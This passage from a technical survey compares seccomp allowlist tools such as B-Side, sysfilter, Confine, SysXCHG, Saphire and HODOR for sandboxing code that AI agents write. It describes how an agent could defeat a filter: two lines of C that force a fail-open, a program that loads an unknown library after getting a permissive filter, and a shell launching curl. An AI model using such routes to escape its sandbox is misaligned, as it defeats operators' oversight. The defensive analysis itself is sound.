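A tool could keep a list of known wrappers. Chestnut has a built-in detector for glibc's wrappers, but Thévenon and colleagues confirmed that it does not detect those in musl or Go. The list also needs updating whenever a library changes, and it cannot include a wrapper that an agent has just written.

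### B-Side's test for a wrapper

B-Side identifies wrappers by their behavior. For each function that contains a `syscall` instruction, it checks whether the code between the start of the function and that instruction determines the system call number. If not, the number must come from outside the function, and B-Side treats the function as a wrapper.

The test has two phases, because symbolic execution is slow:

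1. B-Side searches back from `syscall` to the start of the function for `mov` instructions and follows the registers they copy. If this leads to a constant, the function is not a wrapper. If it leads to memory or to a register that the function never sets, the function may be one.
2. For these candidates only, B-Side executes the function symbolically from its first instruction to the `syscall`. If `%rax` is still symbolic on arrival, B-Side classifies the function as a wrapper and records which register or stack slot held the number when the function began.

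For glibc's `syscall()`, the first phase traces `%rax` back to `%rdi`, which the function has not set. The second phase confirms that `%rax` holds the caller's first argument. The fragment that keeps its number on the stack also fails the first phase, because the search reaches memory. Symbolic execution then finds a definite 0 or 1, and B-Side correctly concludes the surrounding function is not a wrapper.

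Once B-Side has found a wrapper, it repeats the search described above, but executes toward the wrapper's first instruction instead of the `syscall` instruction. It then reads the system call number from the recorded register or stack slot instead of `%rax`. If one function calls `syscall(186)` and another calls `syscall(202)`, B-Side assigns `gettid` to the first and `futex` to the second.

Thévenon and colleagues checked the test on wrappers from several versions of glibc, musl, Android's C library, Go and Rust. They still call it a heuristic and cite it as one reason B-Side cannot guarantee a complete list. For example, the first phase could go wrong if a function takes the system call number from a constant on one path and from its caller on another, and the search stops at the constant.

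Nested wrappers may cause a different problem. In musl, the C function `__syscall_cp` receives the system call number and passes it to `__syscall_cp_asm`. Only the inner function contains a `syscall` instruction, so B-Side's test, as published, would not classify the outer one as a wrapper. The search would continue through the outer function to all of its callers. It should find every number, but it may no longer link each number to the caller that passed it.

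### Forty call sites and four numbers

An invented example shows how much depends on recognizing a wrapper. A shared library contains a wrapper, and 40 places in the library call it with a total of 30 distinct system call numbers. A program that uses the library can reach only a few of these places, which pass the 4 numbers for `futex`, `gettid`, `getrandom` and `statx` (which reports a file's size and other details). The other 26 numbers include those for `mount` and `ptrace` (which lets one process control another). No other code in the program makes any of the 30 calls. The kernel has 347 system calls, as Linux 5.5 does.

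| What the tool does | Calls it adds | Never needed | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizes the wrapper and searches from the call sites the program reaches | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Misses the wrapper and searches back through all its callers | 30 | 26 | 0 |
| Misses the wrapper, searches only inside it, and allows everything | 347 | 343 | 0 |
| Misses the wrapper, searches only inside it, and drops the call | 0 | 0 | 4 |
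| Misses the wrapper, searches only inside it, and aborts | no list | – | – |

A tool that doesn't recognize the wrapper but searches through all its callers finds the 30 system call numbers they pass and assigns all of them to the one `syscall` instruction inside the wrapper. The allowlist for any program that reaches this instruction then includes all 30, even if the program's own call sites pass only 4. Better pruning of the program's call graph would not remove the excess, because the program does reach the wrapper. The search may also time out, because a widely used wrapper has many callers.

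A tool that searches only inside the wrapper finds no system call number. If it is designed to ignore such calls, the program fails the first time it uses one of the four system calls. In a real program, other code might make some of the same calls, which would put them on the allowlist anyway and hide part of the error.

The tool can also misclassify an ordinary function as a wrapper. Suppose a function receives a flag that is 0 for sending data and 1 for receiving it, and adds 44 to get the system call number. On x86-64, 44 is `sendto` and 45 is `recvfrom`. The value of `%rax` depends on the caller, so it remains symbolic throughout the function. If the tool treats the flag as the system call number, it will find callers that pass 0 and 1 and will list `read` and `write` instead of the `sendto` and `recvfrom` calls the program needs. To avoid this, the tool would have to keep the whole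 expression, 44 plus the flag, and evaluate it for each caller.

A similar problem can occur when the function loads the system call number from a table or a global variable. `%rax` may look symbolic even though no argument holds the number, so the search follows an unrelated argument.

### Why sysfilter misses calls

Thévenon and colleagues write that sysfilter does not support wrappers and so misses system calls, but DeMarinis and colleagues describe a special rule for the most common wrapper, `syscall()`. If no reachable code takes the address of `syscall()`, sysfilter finds the functions that call it directly and traces `%rdi`, which holds the system call number, within each of them. If reachable code does take its address, an indirect call could pass it any number, so sysfilter aborts or warns.

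Both descriptions can be right, because the rule does not apply to other wrappers. DeMarinis and colleagues say that sysfilter aborts or warns when an instruction loads `%rax` from memory. A wrapper like musl's early `__syscall` would not trigger this safeguard, because it copies the system call number from a register that the function never sets. The paper does not explain what sysfilter does in that case. If it collects no constants and continues, it would miss calls without warning. A user who chose warnings over aborting could also get an incomplete list.

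The groups also disagree about how common wrappers are. DeMarinis and colleagues found only two programs whose own dispatching code the analysis could not handle, while Thévenon and colleagues say that a non-negligible share of binaries use wrappers. Differences in their samples probably explain much of the disagreement. The first group studied C and C++ programs of all kinds, while the second selected Debian binaries that contain a `syscall` instruction themselves, including some written in Go and Haskell. Most C programs rely on the library to execute that instruction, so the second sample overrepresents difficult cases.

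This cannot explain the calls that sysfilter missed in six popular applications, which Thévenon and colleagues chose separately. They believe that wrappers are the main cause, but they did not trace each missed call to its origin. The six included Nginx, Redis and SQLite, which DeMarinis and colleagues had run under sysfilter's filters without a failure. Different versions, libraries or tests might account for this discrepancy. Thévenon and colleagues used strace, which records system calls from the moment a program starts, whereas sysfilter's filter takes effect only during loading. A call made before the filter takes effect would appear in the recording but could never fail under the filter.

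The bachelor's thesis *An analysis of system call set extraction tools on configurable Linux binaries* (van der Mark, 2024) suggests another cause. Van der Mark ran sysfilter on BusyBox, a single program that bundles many small Unix utilities. With all the utilities included, sysfilter listed 50 system calls for the stripped binary and 176 for the same build with symbols. Symbols should let sysfilter remove more functions, so they should never make the list longer. The shorter list is also hard to believe, because sysfilter found 47 calls for the separate utility `cat`, which only copies files to its output. Utilities for networking and managing processes seem unlikely to add just three.

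The thesis treats a shorter list as better and does not test whether BusyBox works under either list. The most likely explanation for the missed calls is that sysfilter lost part of the call graph in the stripped binary, which would have nothing to do with wrappers. Until someone traces those calls, it remains uncertain what share of them were missed because of wrappers.

### When the number cannot be found

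Some programs have no fixed set of system call numbers. DeMarinis and colleagues' two exceptions were QEMU, an emulator that can run programs built for other processors, and stress-ng, which puts a computer under heavy load. Both contain code that can make arbitrary system calls, much as `syscall()` does. When QEMU runs a program built for another processor, the calls it makes depend on that program, which an analysis of QEMU's own binary does not cover.

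An agent can write something similar in two lines of C:

```
long nr = atol(argv[1]);
syscall(nr);
```

A program can read a number from its command line and make the system call with that number. No analysis of the binary can find the number, because the binary does not contain it. The tool must then either fail open, permitting every call the instruction might make, or fail closed, permitting only the calls it has identified.

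If the tool fails open here, the whole filter becomes useless. A filter that checks only call numbers applies to the entire process, so permitting all 347 calls for one instruction permits them everywhere. A filter could allow everything from that instruction's address alone, since seccomp supplies the address, but an attacker who controls the process can jump there with any number in `%rax`. Failing open also lets whoever writes the program switch off the restriction by adding those two lines. This hardly matters for a trusted web server, but it matters a great deal when a web page may have influenced the code.

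When the analysis cannot determine a system call's number, leaving the call off the allowlist is a form of failing closed. The program may then break, so tool builders avoid this, although the filter can return an error instead of killing the process. The advantage is that a program cannot gain access to a system call by computing its number in a way the analysis cannot follow. The kernel refuses the call unless the analysis also finds it elsewhere in the program.

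Aborting the analysis, as sysfilter does by default, leaves the operator to decide what to do without an allowlist. This is safe only if the sandbox then refuses to run the program or runs it under another strict filter. If the sandbox instead runs the program with no filter, it fails open.

For code that an agent has just compiled, failing closed looks like the better default. The sandbox could report which function contains the unresolved call, and the agent could replace that call with one to an ordinary library function and recompile, though it may need several attempts. This is an inference from how agents work.

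The agent can't repair the C library, however. If the tool can't analyze a wrapper in glibc, omitting the wrapper's system calls from the allowlists could break nearly every program on the system, and aborting the analysis would leave those programs without allowlists. The operator has to solve this problem once for each library version, for example by specifying which argument of `__syscall_cancel_arch` holds the system call number.

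## Libraries, plugins and child programs

A program's allowlist must also cover the libraries it loads at start-up, the plugins it loads later, and the other programs it launches, which inherit its filter.

### Shared libraries

An allowlist that covered all of glibc would permit nearly every system call, so the tool has to determine which library functions the program can reach and which system calls each of them can make.

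Sysfilter reads the names of the required libraries from the program's file, does the same for each library it finds, and builds a single call graph over all of them. Analyzing only the C library would miss some system calls. DeMarinis and colleagues found that 37% of the Debian binaries use the C++ standard library, which calls `futex` directly, and that cryptographic libraries make calls such as `getrandom` and `keyctl` themselves.

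Analyzing glibc again for every program wastes a lot of work. B-Side does the expensive part once per library and saves the result in a file that Thévenon and colleagues call the library's "shared interface". An invented library with three exported functions (functions that other programs may call) shows what this summary has to contain:

| Exported function | System calls it can make |
|---|---|
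| `checksum` | none |
| `save` | `openat`, `write`, `close` |
| `download` | `socket`, `connect`, `read`, and whatever the caller's progress function does |

A program that uses only `checksum` and `save` gets three system calls from this library and no access to the network. `download` is harder to summarize, because it repeatedly calls a function that the program supplies to display its progress. B-Side can't know that function when it analyzes the library. The summary therefore also records which of the library's functions call which others, which ones take addresses, which are wrappers, and where they call into other libraries. B-Side fills in the gaps for each program:

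1. Load the summaries of all the libraries that the program needs, including those that other libraries need.
2. Starting from the program, find the exported functions it can reach in each library, and collect the code addresses that reachable code loads.
3. Go through the libraries in the opposite order, ending at the program. Link their indirect calls to the collected addresses, and work out the system calls that each exported function can make.
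4. Look up the functions that the program imports, and add their system calls to the ones it makes itself.

The 326 dynamically linked programs in Thévenon and colleagues' sample shared 59 libraries that contain a `syscall` instruction, so B-Side could reuse each library's summary several times on average. Reuse could also help when analyzing an agent's programs. A C program that an agent has just compiled is usually small, and the operator could prepare the glibc summary in advance. The analysis should then take less than the minutes B-Side needs for a server such as Redis, though this is an inference. The operator would have to make a new summary whenever glibc changes.

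Even an accurate summary can list unexpected system calls. *Confine*, by Rostamipoor, Ghavamnia and Polychronakis, describes a tool that derives filters for containers. It traces a chain of calls from the glibc function `fgets`, which reads a line of text, through glibc's handling of fatal errors to `mmap`, which allocates memory. A program that uses `fgets` is therefore allowed to call `mmap` for an error message that it may never print.

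*Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation* also maps library functions to system calls, using both binaries and source code. In addition to the filter, it uses a check inside the kernel to test whether a suspicious call came through a legitimate path in the program.

Start-up code sets a minimum size for almost every allowlist. The program `/bin/false` only reports failure, yet sysfilter lists 40 system calls for it. The functions that load shared libraries run before `main`, and they can reach calls such as `mmap` and `mprotect` (which changes the access permissions on a region of memory). Of the roughly 30,000 binaries that DeMarinis and colleagues analyzed, only `mtcp_restart` had fewer than 40 calls. It has 17, uses no shared libraries and makes its system calls directly.

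Van der Mark obtained 47 system calls for `cat`, only seven more than the list for `/bin/false`. The two results come from different Linux distributions, but they suggest that most of a small utility's list comes from start-up code. An agent's ten-line C program would probably have a list of similar length.

### Plugins

A program's executable lists the libraries it needs at start-up, but not necessarily its plugins. To load a plugin, the program passes a file name to `dlopen`. It then passes a function's name to `dlsym`, which returns the function's address, and the program uses that address to call the function indirectly. The plugin can load under the filter because the loader's system calls are on the allowlist. However, the plugin may need other system calls, and the kernel will refuse them if the tool did not analyze the plugin.

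Sysfilter looks for the library and function names passed to `dlopen` and `dlsym` the same way it looks for system call numbers, by tracing values back to constants. It resolved about 89% of the arguments to `dlsym` but only about 37% of those to `dlopen`. The likely explanation, from Rajagopalan and colleagues, is that programs often contain the names of the functions they look up but read the names of the libraries from configuration files.

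When a program looks up a user or a host name, glibc reads the list of sources to consult, such as local files or a network name server, from `nsswitch.conf` and loads a plugin for each. About half of the `dlsym` arguments that sysfilter could not resolve relate to this mechanism, so sysfilter reads `nsswitch.conf` itself and adds the matching libraries and functions to the analysis. The resulting allowlist is valid only for that configuration, and an administrator who adds a new source should derive the lists again.

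The tools deal with the remaining plugins in several ways:

- Sysfilter accepts a list of additional libraries and functions from the user. B-Side also relies on the user to name the plugins.
- SysPart, the tool of Rajagopalan and colleagues, uses the function names if it has found them all. It searches the system for every library that exports any of them and includes all the matches. If this fails, it runs the program with typical workloads and records what it loads.
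- *Control Flow Graph Recovery for Dynamically Loaded Code via Symbolic Library Resolution* (2026) describes an extension of angr that tries to recover the file name by symbolic execution. If the program decrypts the name, computes it or receives it from outside, the tool may have to fall back on searching the binary for library names and looking through the usual library directories.

Searching for candidates can make the list longer than necessary, because a common function name may match libraries that the program never loads. Test runs can make it too short, because they miss any plugin that the tests don't need. If no method finds the plugin, the safer choice for an agent's code is to leave the unknown calls off the list, as with an unresolved system call number. Otherwise, an agent could write a harmless-looking program that loads an unknown library, get a permissive filter for it,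 and supply the library afterwards.

Plugins are fairly rare in ordinary software. Fewer than 10% of the 557 Debian programs that Thévenon and colleagues examined use `dlopen`. Rostamipoor and colleagues cite an earlier study of 3,174 programs, in which about 3% loaded libraries at run time, and all of those did so while starting up. But the tools that agents use may be less typical. For example, the Python interpreter uses `dlopen` to load extension modules written in C.

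### A parent and its child

Launching another program causes a bigger problem, because the child has to run under its parent's filter. DeMarinis and colleagues explain this with two programs, P1 and P2. P1 needs the system calls `read`, `write`, `rt_sigreturn` and `execve`. P2 needs `read`, `write` and fourteen that P1 doesn't need, including `open`, `mmap`, `clone` and `futex`.

P2 works normally if a user starts it directly. If P1 starts it under a filter made for P1 alone, the kernel allows only two of the sixteen calls that P2 needs. P1's filter therefore has to make room for P2 in advance, and sysfilter offers two ways of doing this:

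| Rule | P1 may make | P2 may make |
|---|---|---|
| Each program alone | 4 | 16 |
| Union | 18 | 18 |
| Hierarchical | 18 | 16 |

Under the union rule, sysfilter merges the lists and gives the result to both programs. P1's list has 4 calls and P2's has 16, with two in common, so the merged list has 18. P1 gains 14 calls that it doesn't need. P2 gains only two, but one of them is `execve`, so an attacker who takes over P2 can use it to start other programs.

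The hierarchical rule also starts P1 with 18 calls, but removes `rt_sigreturn` and `execve` when P2 takes over. Let $S_P$ be the list derived for a program $P$ alone. The hierarchical list $H_P$ then consists of $S_P$ and the hierarchical lists of all the programs that $P$ may launch:

$$H_P = S_P \cup \bigcup_{Q \text{ launched by } P} H_Q$$

DeMarinis and colleagues write that the reduction happens right before P1 calls `execve`. If so, the smaller filter would block that `execve`, which isn't among P2's sixteen calls. P2 probably has to install the smaller filter itself while loading, which would explain why `seccomp` is on its list.

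This rule reduces the privileges of the programs at the end of a chain, but not those of the program at the start. It also stops helping when programs can launch each other. If a shell can start `make` and `make` can start a shell, each program's allowlist has to contain the other's, so the two lists are identical.

### A shell with git, a compiler and an installer

Suppose an agent works in a shell and may run `git`, a C compiler and a package installer. `git` needs network access to fetch a repository. The compiler reads and writes files and starts an assembler and a linker. The installer downloads packages, may change file ownership, and often runs scripts included in the packages.

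The union rule gives all of these calls to every program, so even the compiler can open network connections. Under the hierarchical rule, the compiler gets only the calls that it and its helpers need, but the shell still gets the full list. The installer may get the same list as the shell, because an installation script can start a shell, which can start `git` or any other program. Some of these scripts and programs aren't on the machine when the tool computes the list.

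To apply either rule, the tool needs a list of which programs can start which others. Sysfilter can read this list from a user-supplied file, which DeMarinis and colleagues call a recipe. It can partly automate the recipe by tracing the first argument of `execve`, the path of the new program, but this worked for only about 30% of such arguments. A shell gets most of these paths from commands that the user or agent enters, so they aren't in the binary. DeMarinis and colleagues state that sysfilter is not intended for command interpreters or other applications that start arbitrary programs.

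*SysXCHG* (Gaidis, Atlidakis and Kemerlis, 2023) measured how much privilege inheritance adds to a program's allowlist in practice. Using PaSH, a collection of shell-script benchmarks, it compared the allowlist that sysfilter derives for a program alone with the one the program needs when its filter must also cover all its descendants. The table shows some of the results.

| Program and task | Different programs launched | Calls alone | Calls with descendants |
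|---|---|---|---|
| `bash`, sorting text | 2 | 84 | 102 |
| `bash`, processing audio | 3 | 84 | 173 |
| `bash`, building software packages | 69 | 84 | 176 |
| `make`, building software packages | 3 | 74 | 123 |
| `xargs`, analyzing weather data | 1 | 51 | 109 |

The length of an allowlist depends more on which child programs run than on how many. Three programs added 89 calls to the list for `bash` in the audio task, while 69 programs added 92 in the package build. One child program more than doubled the list for `xargs`, which runs a command on items from its input. Restricting an agent to a few commands may therefore barely shorten its allowlist if one of them is a large program.

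Gaidis and colleagues treat sysfilter's lists for single programs as the minimum each program needs, but those lists already include excess calls from address-taken functions and start-up code. The benchmarks also launched a known set of programs, so a filter for `make` that had to suit any build an agent might run would probably need more than 123 calls.

### Exchanging filters

Gaidis and colleagues avoid inheritance by changing the kernel. SysXCHG attaches a filter to each program file and replaces the old filter when a new program starts:

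1. Before the program runs, a tool derives its allowlist with sysfilter, stores the filter in the program's file and signs the file.
2. When a process calls `execve`, the kernel checks whether the current filter permits that call.
3. The kernel checks the signature of the new program.
4. It removes the filter that came with the old program and installs the one in the new file.

In the package build, `bash` could then run with 84 allowed system calls instead of 176, and `make` with 74 instead of 123. Filters that a program installs itself through the normal seccomp interface still pass to its children and stay in force.

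The signatures are necessary because a process can gain privileges when the filters change. SysXCHG lets a program with no filter in its file make any system call. Without signatures, an attacker could write such a program to disk and start it. The prototype checks signatures only on files that belong to a chosen user group, so, as described, it would let a new program outside that group start with no filter from SysXCHG.

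This is awkward for agents, which create new programs as part of their normal work. If the kernel requires a signature for every program, the agent can't run what it has compiled until a trusted service analyzes and signs it. If the kernel exempts new programs, the restriction doesn't apply to them. An operator could limit them by putting an ordinary inherited filter around the whole session, but that filter would again have to permit every system call that any of the agent's tools needs.

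Exchanging filters also assumes that launching a program is less dangerous than making its system calls directly. That can be true for an attacker who wants to exploit a kernel bug, because `git` and `make` give less control over the exact calls and arguments. Exchanging filters helps less against an agent that wants to send a file to a server, because a shell whose filter forbids network connections can start `curl`, whose filter allows them.

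Exchanging filters adds little running time. On the larger benchmarks, programs slowed by at most 2.74% with ordinary seccomp filters and 1.71% with a faster filter type that Gaidis and colleagues designed. Both maximums came from building packages. Short scripts, whose programs run for only milliseconds, slowed by up to 7.81% with seccomp filters and 3.30% with the faster type. These figures include the time spent checking the signatures but not the time spent deriving the lists. An agent that runs many short commands might slow down by amounts closer to those for short scripts.

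Deployment is a greater obstacle, because SysXCHG adds about 600 lines to Linux kernel 6.0.8. A company that hosts agents on its own servers could maintain such a kernel, but a tool for developers' laptops can hardly require one. Wang and Zheng designed Sandlock to work without administrator privileges, using features that Linux already has. It can pass an `execve` and its arguments to a supervising process, which could, for example, withdraw network access when the work moves from setting up a project to running untrusted code.

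*AgentBouncer* (2026) also makes its decisions while the agent's tools are running. It intercepts system calls, including those that start programs, before the kernel carries them out. The path passed to `execve` is known by then, whereas sysfilter could not determine about 70% of these arguments. AgentBouncer settles common cases, such as starting a trusted system program, without further analysis. It asks a language model whether other requests are necessary and safe for the task, and stores the model's decisions for the rest of the run. Unlike a derived allowlist, it depends on a language model's judgment.

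### One policy for a container

Confine derives a single allowlist for everything in a container. A container is a group of processes that has its own view of the file system and network but shares the kernel with the rest of the machine. A Docker container starts from an image, a package that holds its programs, libraries and files. It often runs several other programs to set up its environment before the main program starts. The standard MongoDB database image, for example, runs `bash`, `chown`, `find`, `id` and `numactl`.

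The simplest way to allow for this would be to analyze every program in the image and merge the results. Rostamipoor and colleagues found that such a list would block fewer than 80 of the 335 system calls in their kernel, since images contain many programs that never run. Confine therefore combines a short recording with static analysis:

1. Start the container and record every program that it launches in the first 30 seconds. The user can change this period or add programs by hand.
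2. Add the libraries that the programs have loaded by then, including plugins.
3. Analyze each program and library to find the C library functions it uses and the system calls it makes directly.
4. Translate the library functions into system calls with a map made from glibc's source code. Confine makes this map once for each glibc version and reuses it.
5. Merge all the results into one filter and apply it to the whole container.
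6. Derive a second filter for the main program alone, and apply it when the preparation is finished.

Confine uses the recording only to choose which programs to analyze, not which system calls to allow, so a call in a rarely used error handler can still get onto the list. But Confine misses any program that first runs after the 30-second recording, unless the user has named it.

To apply the second filter, Confine replaces the main program with a small one that installs the filter and then starts the original with `execve`. The filter therefore has to permit `execve` even if the main program never uses it, as in three of the 27 containers tested. Confine also restricts some arguments. For example, `clone` accepts 53 flags and signals, but the 27 containers used only three combinations of them, so the filter can reject the others.

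A list for a whole container is longer than a list for one program. When van der Mark put `cat` and several versions of BusyBox into containers, Confine always produced much longer lists than sysfilter and Chestnut did for the programs alone, possibly because Confine includes background programs that run in the container.

Rostamipoor and colleagues left out images that launch nothing or only start a shell. An agent's container is often like this. It waits for commands and may first run `git` or a compiler long after the recording has ended. A list based on the first 30 seconds would then allow the system calls the shell needs but break the agent's tools. The operator could name all the tools in advance, but every program in the container could then make any system call that any of those tools needs, and the list would still not account for programs that the agent installs or writes later.

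## Scripts, where the binary is only the interpreter

Agents write much of their code in Python, JavaScript or shell. The binary that runs is then the interpreter, a compiled program that reads and executes the script. A tool that analyzes binaries treats the script as input, so every Python script on the machine gets the same allowlist, whether it adds numbers or downloads files.

Thévenon and colleagues exclude Python, the Java virtual machine and similar runtimes from the scope of their tool, B-Side, and write that these "should be handled very differently". DeMarinis and colleagues also say that their tool, sysfilter, does not suit managed runtime environments.

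In *Santa*, Pancholi, Kellas and colleagues (2026) ran sysfilter and SysPart on interpreted programs anyway, to compare the two tools with one that learns allowlists while cloud services run. They also recorded the system calls each service made while simulated users sent it requests.

| Service | Language | Calls listed by sysfilter | Calls listed by SysPart | Calls recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
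| `productpage` | Python | 173 | 157 | 55 |
| `email` | Python | 173 | 157 | 56 |
| `recommendation` | Python | 173 | 157 | 55 |
| `ratings` | Node.js | 137 | 137 | 39 |
| `currency` | Node.js | 137 | 137 | 53 |
| `payment` | Node.js | 137 | 137 | 53 |

The three Python services do different jobs, but each tool listed the same number of calls for all of them. In the same test, sysfilter listed between 74 and 88 calls for services written in C++. The recordings give only a rough idea of what the services need, because they miss calls that the simulated users did not trigger and include some that came from the container itself.

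### A ten-line script

Suppose a user asks an agent for the total of one column in a spreadsheet file, and the agent writes this:

```
import csv
import sys

total = 0.0
path = sys.argv[1]
with open(path, newline="") as f:
    for row in csv.DictReader(f):
        total += float(row["amount"])

print(total)
```

On Linux, the standard Python interpreter typically makes about eight different system calls to carry out these lines. It opens the file with `openat`, gets its size with `fstat`, checks with `ioctl` whether it is a terminal, finds its position in the file with `lseek`, and then uses `read` and `close`. It prints the total with `write` and ends with `exit_group`. Starting the interpreter requires additional calls, which allocate memory (`mmap` and `brk`), set up signal handling (`rt_sigaction`), fetch random bytes (`getrandom`) and look for modules on disk (`getdents64`). None of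 these calls opens a network connection or starts another program.

The interpreter's allowlist has to permit the system calls behind `os.fork` and `os.execve`, even for a script that uses neither. The interpreter's binary contains the C code for both functions and a table that pairs each function's name with its address. Start-up code reads this table every time Python starts. When a script calls a function by name, the interpreter looks up the address and calls it through a pointer.

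This resembles the table that held `f6` and `f7` in the earlier toy program, except that here running code refers to the table. Sysfilter therefore cannot prune these functions, even with symbols. B-Side counts only addresses that an instruction loads, so it might miss these functions and leave out system calls that some scripts need.

Some builds of Python include the code for network sockets in the interpreter's binary, and others put it in a separate extension module. If it is separate, the operator has to add the module to the analysis, or scripts that use the network will fail. The allowlist then permits the socket calls for the summing script too.

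A better analysis of the binary would not help much. The interpreter has to work for every script, so the set of calls it legitimately needs is the union of what all possible scripts need:

$$G_{\text{interpreter}} = \bigcup_{s} G_s$$

An analysis of the interpreter alone correctly includes `socket` and `execve`, because the interpreter can call both. The summing script needs neither, but determining that requires analyzing the script as well.

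### Analyzing the interpreter and the script

Maquelin (2022), in *System Call Argument Filtering for Interpreted Languages*, explains why a tool needs to analyze both. The script shows which built-in functions it uses, but not which system calls those functions make. That information is in the interpreter. A tool can combine the two as follows:

1. Analyze the interpreter once, and record which system calls each built-in function can make.
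2. Analyze the script, together with any libraries in the same language, and list the built-in functions it can call.
3. Look up the system calls for those functions, and add the ones the interpreter needs for itself.

Let $F(s)$ be the set of built-in functions that the script $s$ can call, $M(f)$ the system calls that function $f$ can make, and $B$ the calls that the interpreter needs for any script. The allowlist is then

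$$S_s = B \cup \bigcup_{f \in F(s)} M(f)$$

Part of a simplified map for Python might look like this:

| Built-in function | System calls | Does the summing script use it? |
|---|---|---|
| `open` | `openat`, `fstat`, `ioctl`, `lseek` | yes |
| `float` | none | yes |
| `print` | `write` | yes |
| `os.remove` | `unlink` | no |
| `os.system` | `clone`, `execve`, `wait4` | no |
| `socket.socket` | `socket` | no |

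The summing script would no longer be able to use the network, delete files or run other programs. But the analysis has to work function by function, because Python imports the `os` module every time it starts, and a tool that permitted every system call that the imported modules can make would put `execve` on every list. The tool also has to analyze the library code that the script uses, because `csv.DictReader` is written in Python and calls further functions.

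### Saphire

*Saphire* (Bulekov, Jahanshahi and Egele, 2021) applied this method to PHP, the language of WordPress and many other web applications. The tool builds a call graph from the interpreter's binary and runs PHP's test suite to find the targets of indirect calls. It then parses the web application's source code to find which built-in functions each script uses, and creates a seccomp filter for each script.

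According to BUseclab's *Saphire* code repository, mapping the interpreter can take more than 30 minutes, partly because this step also builds PHP. Analyzing a web application then takes a few minutes. The operator repeats the mapping only when the interpreter changes. A ten-line script should take much less time to analyze than a web application, unless it uses large libraries.

Bulekov and colleagues tested Saphire on 21 web applications and plugins with known vulnerabilities. It blocked the attacks and slowed real applications by less than 2%. It also did not interfere with legitimate requests, which the researchers generated automatically and by hand. As with any such test, that last result covers only the code that the requests reached.

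The map may be incomplete. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2023) found in *HODOR* that Saphire's static analysis of the C library misses `clone` in the function that starts threads and `execve` in the function `system`. A script that relies on either call could break. The run through PHP's test suite might fill such gaps, which would explain why Bulekov and colleagues saw no failures.

A PHP server keeps its processes running and uses each one for many requests. Because a process cannot relax its seccomp filter, it can't switch from one script's allowlist to another's. Lei and Shue, in *Making (Only) the Right Calls*, point out that Saphire's users must either restart the process or reserve a separate group of processes for each script. An agent's scripts mostly avoid this problem because running `python sum.py` starts a new interpreter, and a small launcher could install the filter after start-up,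 just before the script's first line. The problem would return if the agent worked in a notebook, where one interpreter stays open and runs one fragment of code after another.

### HODOR

HODOR, a tool by Wang and colleagues, derives allowlists for JavaScript programs that run on Node.js. It links the call graphs of all the layers between a script and the kernel. For example, if a script calls `child_process.exec` to run a command, HODOR follows the call from Node.js's own JavaScript code to the C++ function `Spawn`, then to `uv_spawn` in the library libuv, and through the C library to `execve`.

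HODOR needs the source code of Node.js and its libraries, and it replaces glibc with musl because the analysis framework could not process glibc. However, it can distinguish between different callers of the same function, which a simpler analysis would merge. All of libuv's file operations pass through one function, which contains a branch for each operation. If the call graph ignored the caller, a script that only checks a file's permissions would also be allowed the system calls for writing files. HODOR copies the function for each caller and deletes the branches that the caller cannot reach. This and a similar treatment of function pointers shortened the allowlists to about 71% of their previous length.

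Wang and colleagues tested HODOR on 169 packages with known vulnerabilities that let an attacker run code or commands. Its allowlists contained 66 of 335 system calls on average. Node.js needs 28 calls on its main thread before it runs any application, and 39 of the packages needed no others. Three larger projects, json-server, Express and Koa, needed between 61 and 64 calls. Sysfilter's list for the Node.js services had 137 calls, more than twice as many, but the comparison is only approximate because the programs and versions differed.

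HODOR obtained the number 28 by running Node.js with no application and recording the calls it made, not by static analysis. The recording may have missed any call that the engine makes only under certain conditions, such as when it runs short of memory.

One of the 169 packages crashed under HODOR because it contained Python scripts as well as JavaScript. HODOR does not analyze Python, so its allowlist omitted system calls that Python needed. This failure looks more serious for agents than its frequency suggests, since a single agent task may easily combine JavaScript, Python and shell commands.

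The other 168 packages ran correctly. The tests executed about 70% of the packages' own lines on average, but only 34% with dependencies included. For json-server, Express and Koa, all 135 tests passed but covered just 11% of the lines, including dependencies. The tests would not have revealed a system call missing from the allowlist if only the unexecuted code used it.

For packages that launch other programs, HODOR ran the commands that the packages issued during their tests and added the recorded system calls to their allowlists. This lengthened the lists of 98 packages by an average of about 50 calls each. Shell scripts would depend even more on this step, because they do most of their work by launching other programs.

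### Switching lists while a script runs

A single web request often runs several PHP scripts, and Saphire gives the whole request one allowlist. Lei and Shue give each script its own. In their example, `req1.php` includes `dep2.php` if the request comes from an administrator and `dep3.php` otherwise. Both include `dep4.php`. Saphire would let all four scripts make any call that one of them needs. If only `dep2.php` needs a call, Lei and Shue's system allows it when that script starts and blocks it again when the script ends.

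The system represents each request as a finite automaton, a set of states with rules for moving between them. Each script has its own state and allowlist, and a security-critical function can have its own too. For example, `eval`, which executes text as code, could get a state that permits no system calls. When PHP enters or leaves a script, an added instruction notifies a kernel module, which changes the state. Seccomp cannot do this because its filters have no information about which script is running.

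Lei and Shue compared several system call lists for PHP to find out how much the script analysis contributes. Sysfilter listed 159 calls for the interpreter, and Confine listed 194 for a PHP container. Saphire's map of all built-in functions contained 123, and Lei and Shue's contained 119. The WordPress scripts needed 32 on average. The drop from 119 to 32 is a fairer measure of the contribution than the drop from 159, because sysfilter's list includes the calls PHP makes before it starts handling a request and the other two counts exclude them. An agent's script would get a similar benefit only if the sandbox installed the filter after the interpreter had started.

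Lei and Shue checked for breakage by using WordPress as an administrator and as ordinary users. The system did not block any legitimate call, but the tests covered only 54% of the code. Switching allowlists for each script added less than 3% to response times on average, compared with about 5% for Saphire in the same test. The 5% figure is higher than the one Bulekov and colleagues had measured for Saphire, possibly because the workloads differed.

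Maquelin tried to tighten Saphire's filters in another way, by restricting the arguments of system calls. Symbolic execution of the PHP interpreter produced restrictions for fewer than 10% of the arguments, and the resulting filters interfered with normal use. Values recorded during test runs gave restrictions for about 40%. The static method could be expected to do poorly, because argument values often come from the script or its input and are not in the interpreter's binary.

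Compiled programs can also benefit from rules for smaller units. GoLeash, a tool for Go, has separate rules for each package, so a package that only parses text can be denied network access even though another package in the same process needs it. An ordinary seccomp filter could hardly make this distinction, because it receives the address of the instruction that made the call, and Go packages usually share a few system call wrappers, so the address does not identify the package. Unlike HODOR and Saphire, GoLeash does not need to map an interpreter, because the packages' own code is in the binary.

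### Code that the script analysis cannot resolve

The script analysis has the same weakness as the analysis of binaries. It works well if the code names its functions directly, but Python, JavaScript and PHP all let a program choose a function while it runs. Each of these Python lines causes a different difficulty:

```
getattr(os, name)(argument)
exec(text)
importlib.import_module(name)
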